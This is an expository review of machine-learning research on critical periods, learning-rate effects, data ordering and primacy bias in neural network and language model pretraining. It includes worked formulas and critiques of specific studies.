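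Feature competition could explain this pattern. During the deficit, the network can tell from the corruption which half an image belongs to, so it has little residual error from which to learn other differences between the halves. It still has to use image content to tell the clean classes apart. Pawlak did not test this explanation. He concludes that resets work less well for such partial deficits, but gives no accuracy figures for a reset in this experiment.

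### Why large steps cannot settle in a sharp valley

Pawlak's experiments show that larger steps help but don't explain why. Kim and Lee worked out one possible explanation in the linear network with parallel pathways, based on *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss at a solution.

Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along the steepest direction is about ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the sharpness. The gradient is Sx, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. If ηS is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. If ηS is above 2, each step ends farther away on the other side. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

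In a pathway with L layers of equal strength w, a small change in one layer changes the output by w^(L−1) times as much. For a mode that the network has fully learned, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of these factors over all the layers. With two pathways and shares σ₁ and σ₂, this gives

S = L(σ₁^(2−2/L) + σ₂^(2−2/L))

For more than two layers, the exponent is above 1, so halving a share more than halves its term. Two equal shares therefore give a flatter solution than one large share. An equal split across H pathways multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L−1) compared with a single dominant pathway.

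For L = 20, H = 2 and a mode of strength 1, the solution with a single dominant pathway has a sharpness of 20, and an equal split has a sharpness of 20 × 2^(−0.9), or about 10.7. A solution becomes unstable when its sharpness exceeds 2/η, so the single-pathway solution is unstable at learning rates above 0.1, while the equal split stays stable up to about 0.187. Between these rates, only solutions that share the signal to some extent are stable.

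The range of rates depends on depth:

| Layers per pathway | Sharpness with one dominant pathway | Sharpness with an equal split | Rebalancing starts above | Rebalancing is complete at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | no rebalancing | no rebalancing |
| 3 | 3 | 2.38 | 0.667 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.7 | 0.100 | 0.187 |

Greater depth thus lets a small lead grow into near-total dominance, but also makes that dominance easier to undo with large steps.

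### How oscillation moves signal to the weaker pathway

In Kim and Lee's simulations, training with a large learning rate had two phases. At first the weights were small, so the sharpness was low and one pathway took the lead, as the growth law predicts. As the leading pathway approached the full strength of the mode, the sharpness rose above 2/η. The output then swung above and below the target, and signal gradually moved from the leading pathway to the other.

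The three-layer case shows why the swings don't simply cancel out. With infinitely small steps, 1/w changes equally fast in both pathways, so the gap between them never closes. A finite step changes w to w + ηrw², where r is the residual. Expanding the reciprocal gives

1/w → 1/w − ηr + η²r²w

to second order. If the residual is r in one step and −r in the next, the middle terms cancel. What remains is an increase of about 2η²r²w, which is larger in the stronger pathway.

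Suppose w is 1 in the stronger pathway and 0.2 in the weaker one, η is 0.7, and the residual alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. After two steps, 1/w has risen from 1 to 1.010 in the stronger pathway and from 5 to 5.002 in the weaker one. Both pathways have shrunk slightly, so the output is too small on average. Training corrects this by lowering 1/w by the same amount in both, which leaves the stronger pathway smaller than it was at the start and the weaker one larger.

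This shift stops once the sharpness falls to 2/η, so a moderately large learning rate gives only a partial balance. For the 20-layer example, the sharpness formula implies a split of about 81 to 19 at a rate of 0.14 and 72 to 28 at 0.16. The split becomes equal only at 0.187.

Much larger steps could push the leading pathway's weights past zero. Kim and Lee calculated the highest learning rate at which a single pathway always recovers from an overshoot, which is about 0.29 for the 20-layer example. That limit is high enough to balance two pathways, but fully balancing ten pathways of that depth would need a rate of about 0.79. They suggest that training could avoid the problem by starting with small steps and enlarging them after the most fragile phase.

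In a network with several modes, the strongest mode further limits the usable learning rate, because strong modes are sharper than weak ones. In the 2023 experiments that blocked one of two four-layer pathways, the two strongest modes had strengths of about 3.87 and 2.65, and the learning rate was 0.01. By the sharpness formula, rebalancing would start at about 0.066 for the stronger mode and 0.116 for the other, far above the rate used. Above 0.093, even an equal split of the strongest mode is unstable, so no constant rate could have both rebalanced the second mode and let the first one settle.

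Large learning rates can also reduce the advantage of a shallower pathway. With small learning rates, a three-layer pathway dominates a seven-layer one. For a mode of strength 1, the flattest solution gives the shallower pathway about 81 percent of the signal and the deeper one 19 percent. Kim and Lee's simulations approached these flattest splits when the learning rate was just large enough to make every other split unstable.

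They found the same change in a nonlinear (tanh) network with two three-layer pathways. One pathway dominated at a small learning rate, but the two ended up with nearly equal shares at a rate near the upper end of the predicted range. The nonlinear networks generally needed slightly higher rates than the linear theory predicts.

The proofs cover less than the simulations. Kim and Lee proved the sharpness formula and that the imbalance shrinks near an equal split if the sharpness stays close to 2/η. They did not prove that a network dominated by one pathway always gets near an equal split.

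### Does a constant learning rate rule out this explanation?

Achille and colleagues had concluded from experiments at constant learning rates that a falling rate cannot explain critical periods. But their highest rate was only 0.005, so the experiments don't show that the damage would persist at a high rate. Pawlak's resets suggest that much of it would not. Neither study trained a network at a constant rate of 0.1.

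Even at a constant learning rate η, training steps can have less effect as a network's weights grow. Many networks contain *normalization layers*, which rescale the signals passing through them, so doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged. After the doubling, a change of a given size is half as large relative to the weights, and the gradient is also half as large. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an *effective learning rate*, which for gradient descent is η divided by the squared length of the weight vector, so doubling the weights divides it by four.

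This matters for the constant-rate evidence because the networks that Achille and colleagues trained had normalization layers. Their experiment on handwritten digits also used no weight decay. Without it, gradient steps tend to increase the norm of the weights before a normalization layer, so the effective learning rate probably fell during that experiment even though the nominal rate stayed constant.

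Lyle and colleagues propose keeping the length of the weights fixed and raising the learning rate again when the data change. This improved generalization after warm-starting and in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. It also sped up *grokking*, the jump in test accuracy that some networks show long after memorising their training examples. Lyle and colleagues suspect that replacing memorised features and replacing outdated ones are the same process. The higher learning rate has to be temporary, because the network needs small steps for fine adjustments.

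Part of shrink and perturb's success may come from the same effect. With λ = 0.6, it multiplies the effective learning rate by about 1.7 for Adam and about 2.8 for plain gradient descent. Ash and Adams used Adam in most of their experiments with the method.

### Is recovery in image networks the same as rebalancing?

Nobody has tested whether Pawlak's networks recovered through the process that Kim and Lee describe. Larger steps undo an effect of early training in both cases, but rebalancing changes only where the linear network stores the signal. Pawlak measured accuracy, which a network can regain without changing how evenly it uses its sources.

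The networks may also recover in different ways. Rebalancing keeps the function the network has learned, whereas the warm-started networks that recovered at high learning rates seemed to have lost much of what they had learned in the first round.

Noise could also explain Pawlak's results. Larger steps amplify the random variation in gradients from small batches. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021), from which Pawlak took the idea of resetting the rate, suggests that pretraining reduces this noise. The network would then explore less and settle in a narrower valley of the loss, where it generalizes worse. Kim and Lee's analysis has no such noise, because every step uses all the data.

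Small batches can also slow recovery. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) analyses two ReLU units that pretraining has made almost identical. Only inputs that activate one unit and not the other can drive them apart, and if the units differ by an angle δ, these are a fraction δ/π of the data. With δ = 0.001 and 128 examples per batch, one appears about every 25 steps. Gradient flow averages over all possible inputs, so it can mispredict how long the network takes to adapt.

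A direct test would use the two-branch network from the experiments that blurred one half of each image. After the blur ends, researchers could reset the learning rate and measure loss sharpness, accuracy and how strongly each unit responds to each half. If accuracy recovered while the units still responded mainly to one half, rebalancing would not explain the recovery.

### When does the window close?

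If a critical period has a definite end, developers could concentrate compute-intensive training methods before it. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) looked for this point by measuring how far a network's weights have turned away from their random starting direction. They plot this distance against the training epoch, divide each axis by its maximum value and fit a straight line to each stretch of five epochs. They consider the period over when the slope falls below 45 degrees, a threshold they chose from early experiments. A 45-degree slope corresponds to roughly the average speed of turning over the whole run.

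To check the method, they trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch, then switched to one copy. They tried every possible switching epoch in a 200-epoch run. Switching at epoch 24 was enough to get nearly the full benefit of the extra copies, and the slope fell below 45 degrees at the same epoch. The learning rate was still at its starting value, so a falling rate did not cause this turning point.

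But the experiment only shows when a network has had enough extra augmentation. To find out when a network stops being able to benefit from it, Fukase and colleagues would have had to start the augmentation late. They also did not test whether a deficit does less harm after epoch 24.

Another of their experiments shows that late data can greatly affect accuracy. After the critical period, they trained on only 1 percent of the images per epoch. Returning to the full augmented set for just the last epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

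The method still saves computation. On five image datasets, it cut the training time of a 50-layer ResNet by 49 to 66 percent and changed its accuracy by −2.4 to +1.0 percentage points.

### A separate window for each feature

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, proposes that each feature has its own critical period, which begins when the network starts to form that feature. The network as a whole may therefore have no single time when its critical period closes. Many features form at once early in training, so their separate periods could look like one.

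LeDoux's argument starts from the order of the training examples. If a network takes a step on batch A and then computes the gradient for batch B, the result is approximately

g_B − ηH_B g_A

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches before the step and H_B is the matrix of curvatures for B. The second term depends on which batch came first. It grows with the learning rate and vanishes for infinitely small steps. If the order changes randomly every epoch, these terms largely cancel over time, but if it stays the same they can add up. LeDoux expects them to have the most influence on a feature while it is forming, when the curvature is high.

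In the experiment, LeDoux trained a small transformer on only 0.3 percent of the possible pairs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. With a new random order every epoch, test accuracy was 0.3 percent after 5,000 epochs. With one random order repeated every epoch, it reached 99.5 percent at epoch 659. When LeDoux sorted the pairs by the remainder of the first number after division by 99, the network reached the same accuracy at epoch 487. Sorting the pairs by the answer prevented any learning.

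The order also influenced which features the network learned. When the pairs were sorted in steps of 99, a wave of frequency 101 dominated the network's input weights by the third epoch. This frequency, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded, appeared from all six random starts. Frequencies 202, 404 and 808 became prominent at epochs 21, 39 and 61. Order had much less effect when data were plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs, training was only about 20 percent faster with a repeated order than with reshuffling.

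These staggered dates fit the idea of separate windows, but LeDoux used each order throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show when the order mattered for each wave. LeDoux presents the separate windows as an expectation. Changing the order for short periods at different times would test it.

The blocked-pathway experiments in linear networks provide more direct evidence, since the timing of the block determined which modes it affected.

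## 2024 to 2026: what early data does in language model pretraining

A language model's *pretraining* usually starts with a large, varied collection of text, mostly web pages. Towards the end, developers often switch to smaller, more selective collections of mathematics, code or other specialised text, a stage called *mid-training*. They then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. All this text enters through the same input and changes the same weights, so sources used at different stages compete. Earlier text has an advantage because the weights already encode it when training on the next source begins.

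If that head start permanently harms how well the network learns later data, the network has a *primacy bias*. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured this bias by comparing pairs of networks of the same size. One network trained on the target data from the start, and the other trained on different data first. Both then had the same second phase of training, with no reset of the weights, the optimizer or the learning rate. The bias is the difference between their final errors on the target data.

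### Random labels in small image networks

The first experiments trained pairs of networks with two hidden layers on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. For the first 30,000 updates, one network in each pair trained on correct labels and the other on fixed random labels. Both then trained for another 120,000 updates. Three of every four of these updates used correct labels, and the fourth used a new set of randomly labeled images.

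Narrow networks that were first trained on random labels ended up less accurate on the correct ones. The harm fell sharply with width and almost disappeared in the widest networks. Networks of the same narrow width did well if they started with the correct labels, so the narrow networks weren't too small for the task. The harm remained even though the narrow networks had forgotten the early random labels, as shown by a large drop in their accuracy on these labels during the second phase.

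Competition for a shared residual can't easily explain this, because the networks had separate output layers for the two tasks, so learning the random labels used up none of the residual for the correct ones. The tasks shared only the hidden units, so Harwani and Zheng listed the most active units at the end of each phase and divided the number of units on both lists by the number on either. In a layer of 100 units, for example, two lists of ten that shared five units would give 5/15, or 0.33, while two random lists would give about 0.05. This overlap generally fell as width increased, as did the harm. Harwani and Zheng suggest that a wide network can learn the target with units that the early task hardly used, while a narrow one has to repurpose units that the early task relied on.

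The evidence for this is a correlation across widths. Both tasks used images from the same collection, so a unit could be active in both phases because of what the images look like, regardless of their labels. Resetting the shared units at the start of the second phase would test this more directly. The learning rate was constant, which rules out a falling rate as the cause, but memorising random labels may have enlarged the weights, so that later steps changed them proportionally less. Harwani and Zheng did not try raising the learning rate after the first phase, although doing so had undone most early damage in other image networks.

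### English first or English second

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The models processed text as individual bytes, which in English are mostly single characters. The first half of training used either English or one other corpus (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three of every four updates used English and the fourth used the other corpus. The English came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, or TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

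At all three sizes, models trained first on another corpus finished with a higher loss on English. The size of the gap depended on the corpus, but the gap remained at a billion weights, whereas in the image networks it had almost disappeared as width increased. Harwani and Zheng increased the training data with model size so that even the largest model would remain short of capacity, and they attribute the remaining gap to the larger models having more to learn.

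Their training schedule makes this doubtful. The smallest model processed about 2.9 bytes of text per weight and the largest only 1.4, so the data grew more slowly than the models. Both figures are very low for pretraining, which often uses dozens of *tokens* (words or word fragments, each usually several bytes long) per weight. With so little text, the final English loss probably depends heavily on how much English a model has seen, although Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge.

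### Exposure Therapy

As a remedy, Harwani and Zheng propose *Exposure Therapy*, which mixes some of the later data into training from the beginning. They pick a fixed sample of the later corpus, and at each step, with a set probability, the training program replaces the scheduled batch with one from this sample. The sample also stays in the later corpus, so the method needs no extra data or training steps. For the language models, the sample was 10 percent of the English corpus and the probability stayed at 30 percent throughout training.

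Exposure Therapy lowered the English loss of models that began training on another corpus, at every size and with all four corpora. It also lowered the combined loss, which weights English and the other corpus equally. In separate experiments with small text classifiers, Harwani and Zheng looked for the lowest replacement rate that recovered 90 percent of the accuracy of a model trained on the target first. The smallest models needed a rate of 20 to 30 percent, and larger ones needed little or no replacement.

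### More English or earlier English?

The two kinds of language model differed in how much English they saw as well as in when they saw it. The schedule gives these shares of English updates:

| Training | First half | Second half | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other corpus first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other corpus first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

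A model that began with English trained on 2.3 times as much English as a model that began with another corpus. This alone could explain its lower English loss. Exposure Therapy increased the amount of English by half, so the extra English could also explain its benefit.

The amount of data from each corpus could also explain the combined loss. If each additional batch from a corpus helps less than the last, an even split between the two corpora should give the lowest average loss. The English-first models had the most uneven split and generally the highest combined loss. Models that began with another corpus had lower loss, and those trained with Exposure Therapy, which had the most even split, had the lowest.

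One variation that Harwani and Zheng tested does suggest that order matters. They trained models with 100 million weights first on English and then only on another corpus, with half of the updates for each. Exposure Therapy now applied to the other corpus and raised its share to 65 percent, leaving 35 percent for English. The combined loss still fell for all four corpora, although the split was less even. For code and mathematics, the loss on the later corpus hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from English, even though the models had trained on it less.

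Harwani and Zheng suggest that early mixing helps a model find a solution that suits both corpora and so forget less English in the second half. This is evidence that the order affects how well a model retains early data, rather than how well it learns later data. The loss on the later corpus did fall for German and Finnish, but the models had also seen 30 percent more of that corpus.

The image experiments are less vulnerable to this problem. Although the networks that began with the correct labels had 120,000 target updates and the others had 90,000, these updates reused a small set of images, and Harwani and Zheng measured the difference only after accuracy had levelled off.

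### The same data at different times

A cleaner test is to move a fixed amount of data to different points in training. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mixture. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich data in a different tenth of training.

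The code-rich data helped most late in training, but not always at the very end. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training, the code-rich data helped most just before the drop. Bergsma and colleagues could identify the best point by measuring a finished model's loss on its own training batches in their original order. The loss was lowest on batches from the period where code-rich data helped most. On many early batches, it was about the same as on text the model had never seen.

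They trace much of this pattern to weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Early updates therefore fade. If ηλ is 0.0001, 37 percent of an update remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000. An update can also lose its usefulness before it decays away, because the other weights have changed. Harwani and Zheng used no weight decay in their language models, so the effects of early data may have lasted longer there than they would in ordinary pretraining.

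The learning rate also affects which order of training data works best. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens. Sorting the text so that the best came last worked much better than shuffling when the learning rate was constant. The advantage shrank when the rate fell during training, so that the best text arrived when the weight updates were smallest.

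*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found in over 250 runs that changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse the ranking of two data orders. Its main model, with 630 million weights, had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematical text. With a constant learning rate, the loss on mathematics was lowest when all the mathematics came at the end. With a rate that fell throughout, it was better to start the mathematics earlier and mix it with web text.

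The paper explains this with a simple model in which some features can be learned only from the mathematical text. The average error in a feature of strength λ (here a property of the data, unrelated to weight decay) shrinks by a factor of e^(−λR), where

R = ∫ η(t) γ(t) dt

and γ(t) is the share of mathematics in the batch at time t. Suppose that mathematics makes up 10 percent of the data and the learning rate falls steadily from 1 to 0 over one unit of time. Placing all the mathematics at the end gives R = 0.005. Spreading it evenly gives R = 0.05, ten times as much learning.

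With a constant rate of 1, R is 0.1 in both cases. Placing the mathematics last is then better because it removes more of the random error that noisy gradients added to the mathematical features. In this model, the web text does not use up the residual for those features or take the units they need. An effect of data order is therefore not in itself evidence that sources compete.

Harwani and Zheng kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. If their models behave like those in *Data Schedules*, a given amount of English should have helped more when it came late in training. This makes the difference in the quantity of English a more likely explanation for their language-model gap, though their models started from random weights instead of continuing from a long pretraining.

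Developers can introduce data late in training while the learning rate is still high. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* varied when the rate began to fall in 19 sets of runs. The best results came from keeping the rate high when mathematics data was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 percent of the period that included this data. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), using more curated text in the final tenth of training helped when the rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually.

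### Can fine-tuning catch up?

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, argue for teaching reasoning early. They pretrained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. For three of the four models, a fifth of the text consisted of reasoning data, mostly questions and answers in mathematics, code and science. They then fine-tuned all four on more reasoning data:

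| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 26.6% |
| None | Twice as many examples | 34.0% |
| Small, high-quality set | Normal | 37.3% |
| Large, diverse set | Normal | 46.7% |
| Both sets | Normal | 51.0% |

Doubling the fine-tuning data did not close the gap, and Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a weak foundation. But the amounts of data again differ greatly. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, while normal fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, at one-sixtieth of the peak pretraining learning rate. The reasoning data was also spread throughout pretraining. The experiment therefore shows the value of training on a large amount of reasoning data at high learning rates, but it doesn't compare placing that data early with placing it late.

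### The last stretch of pretraining

Late data can also have effects that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a model with 1 billion weights that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each, with each copy using a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or text about safety. The safety text described harmful requests and unsafe draft answers, and critiqued the drafts. All six then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

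At that point the copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained them to prefer the better of two answers to ordinary questions. As a side effect, the models refused fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished pretraining on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on safety text. Training by trial and error on an arithmetic task also lowered the refusal rate, by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

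Two more copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Since the amounts were equal, this difference comes from the order, and the later data had more effect. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so it did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

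The last 500 million tokens had a smaller effect on models with more earlier training. The advantage of safety text over web text was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The early data may have made the models harder to change, which would be a kind of primacy, or the last stretch may have been too small a share of the total. A stretch of 5 million tokens after 49 billion, about the same share as 500 million after 4 trillion, also had almost no effect. This supports the second explanation, but the shorter stretch also contained a hundred times less text, which could itself explain the small effect.

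In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found other signs that recent data has more influence on a model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and watermarked some of the text by adding faint noise to its internal representation. Their test detected the watermark more reliably in text used late in training. They also put the answers to some benchmark questions in the training data. Four repetitions raised the final score on these questions by only about one percentage point, because the model had forgotten much of what it learned from them. This result concerns specific examples, so general features learned from the same text may have lasted longer.

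### Which data moves a model most

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) analysed existing training runs instead of changing the order of the training data. They used 18 runs of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 saved versions from each run. They measured each update's influence by how much it reduced the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones.

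In a model with 1.4 billion weights, average influence peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. In the last part of training, up to a tenth of the examples pushed the weights away from their final values. The late decline in influence is partly a result of measuring influence by the drop in squared distance to the final weights. If a weight moves from 0 to 10 over training, a step from 4 to 5 reduces the squared distance from 36 to 25, a drop of 11, while an equal step from 8 to 9 reduces it by only 3. The result is therefore weak evidence that late data matters less.

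Comparisons between kinds of text at the same stage don't have this problem. Nishida and colleagues found that literary text pointed more towards the final weights early in training, while text about science and technology did later. This shift was broadly consistent across the runs. It might help developers decide when to use each kind of text, but the measure can't predict the effect of a different order, because changing the order would change the final weights.

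### Why size protects a model

Large models may resist primacy bias because they have more room for new features. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) works out how the size of the hidden layer affects learning when a linear network trains on several tasks at once. Each task has its own features and output weights, but all tasks share a hidden layer with N units. After enough training, the network keeps the N features with the largest *utility*, defined as a feature's strength multiplied by its task's frequency.

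Suppose one task makes up 95 percent of the data and another 5 percent, and the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The best feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05, so a network needs five units to learn that feature, and with only four it learns nothing about the rare task.

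If δ is the residual of the common tasks and μ is their largest utility, the gradient from these tasks is at most 2√(μδ). A wide network can bring δ close to zero, after which the common tasks hardly move the weights and the network keeps what it learns from rare tasks. In a narrow network, δ stays large, and updates for the common tasks keep overwriting the rare features. Success on one task can protect another because the tasks have separate targets, whereas parallel pathways share a target, so one pathway's success leaves the other nothing to learn.

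Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights by adding artificial tasks, such as comparing two made-up symbols, to ordinary text. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In another test, they kept the number of added examples the same but inserted them in bursts, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The longer the gaps between bursts, the worse the models learned the task, as we would expect if other text overwrites what they had learned. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that data order affected the smallest models most.

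Competition for a shared residual doesn't fit well with the gap Harwani and Zheng found in language models. A model that has learned only Finnish predicts English badly, so it still has a large residual to learn from. It might reduce this residual by adapting its old features instead of forming better ones, as linear networks did in matrix completion, but nobody has tested this in language models. Overwriting in models with limited capacity fits the results on forgetting better, including the benefit of Exposure Therapy for the earlier corpus.

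But limited capacity alone doesn't explain the lasting harm in the narrow image networks. In the linear model of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, the final features depend on the current mixture of tasks, not on what the network learned earlier. Both image networks in each pair spent their last 120,000 updates on the same mixture, and the more accurate one shows that the available units could hold a good solution. Harwani and Zheng suspect that the less accurate network lost plasticity, but a nonlinear network can also settle in a poor solution that small updates can't get it out of, even if its weights can still change.
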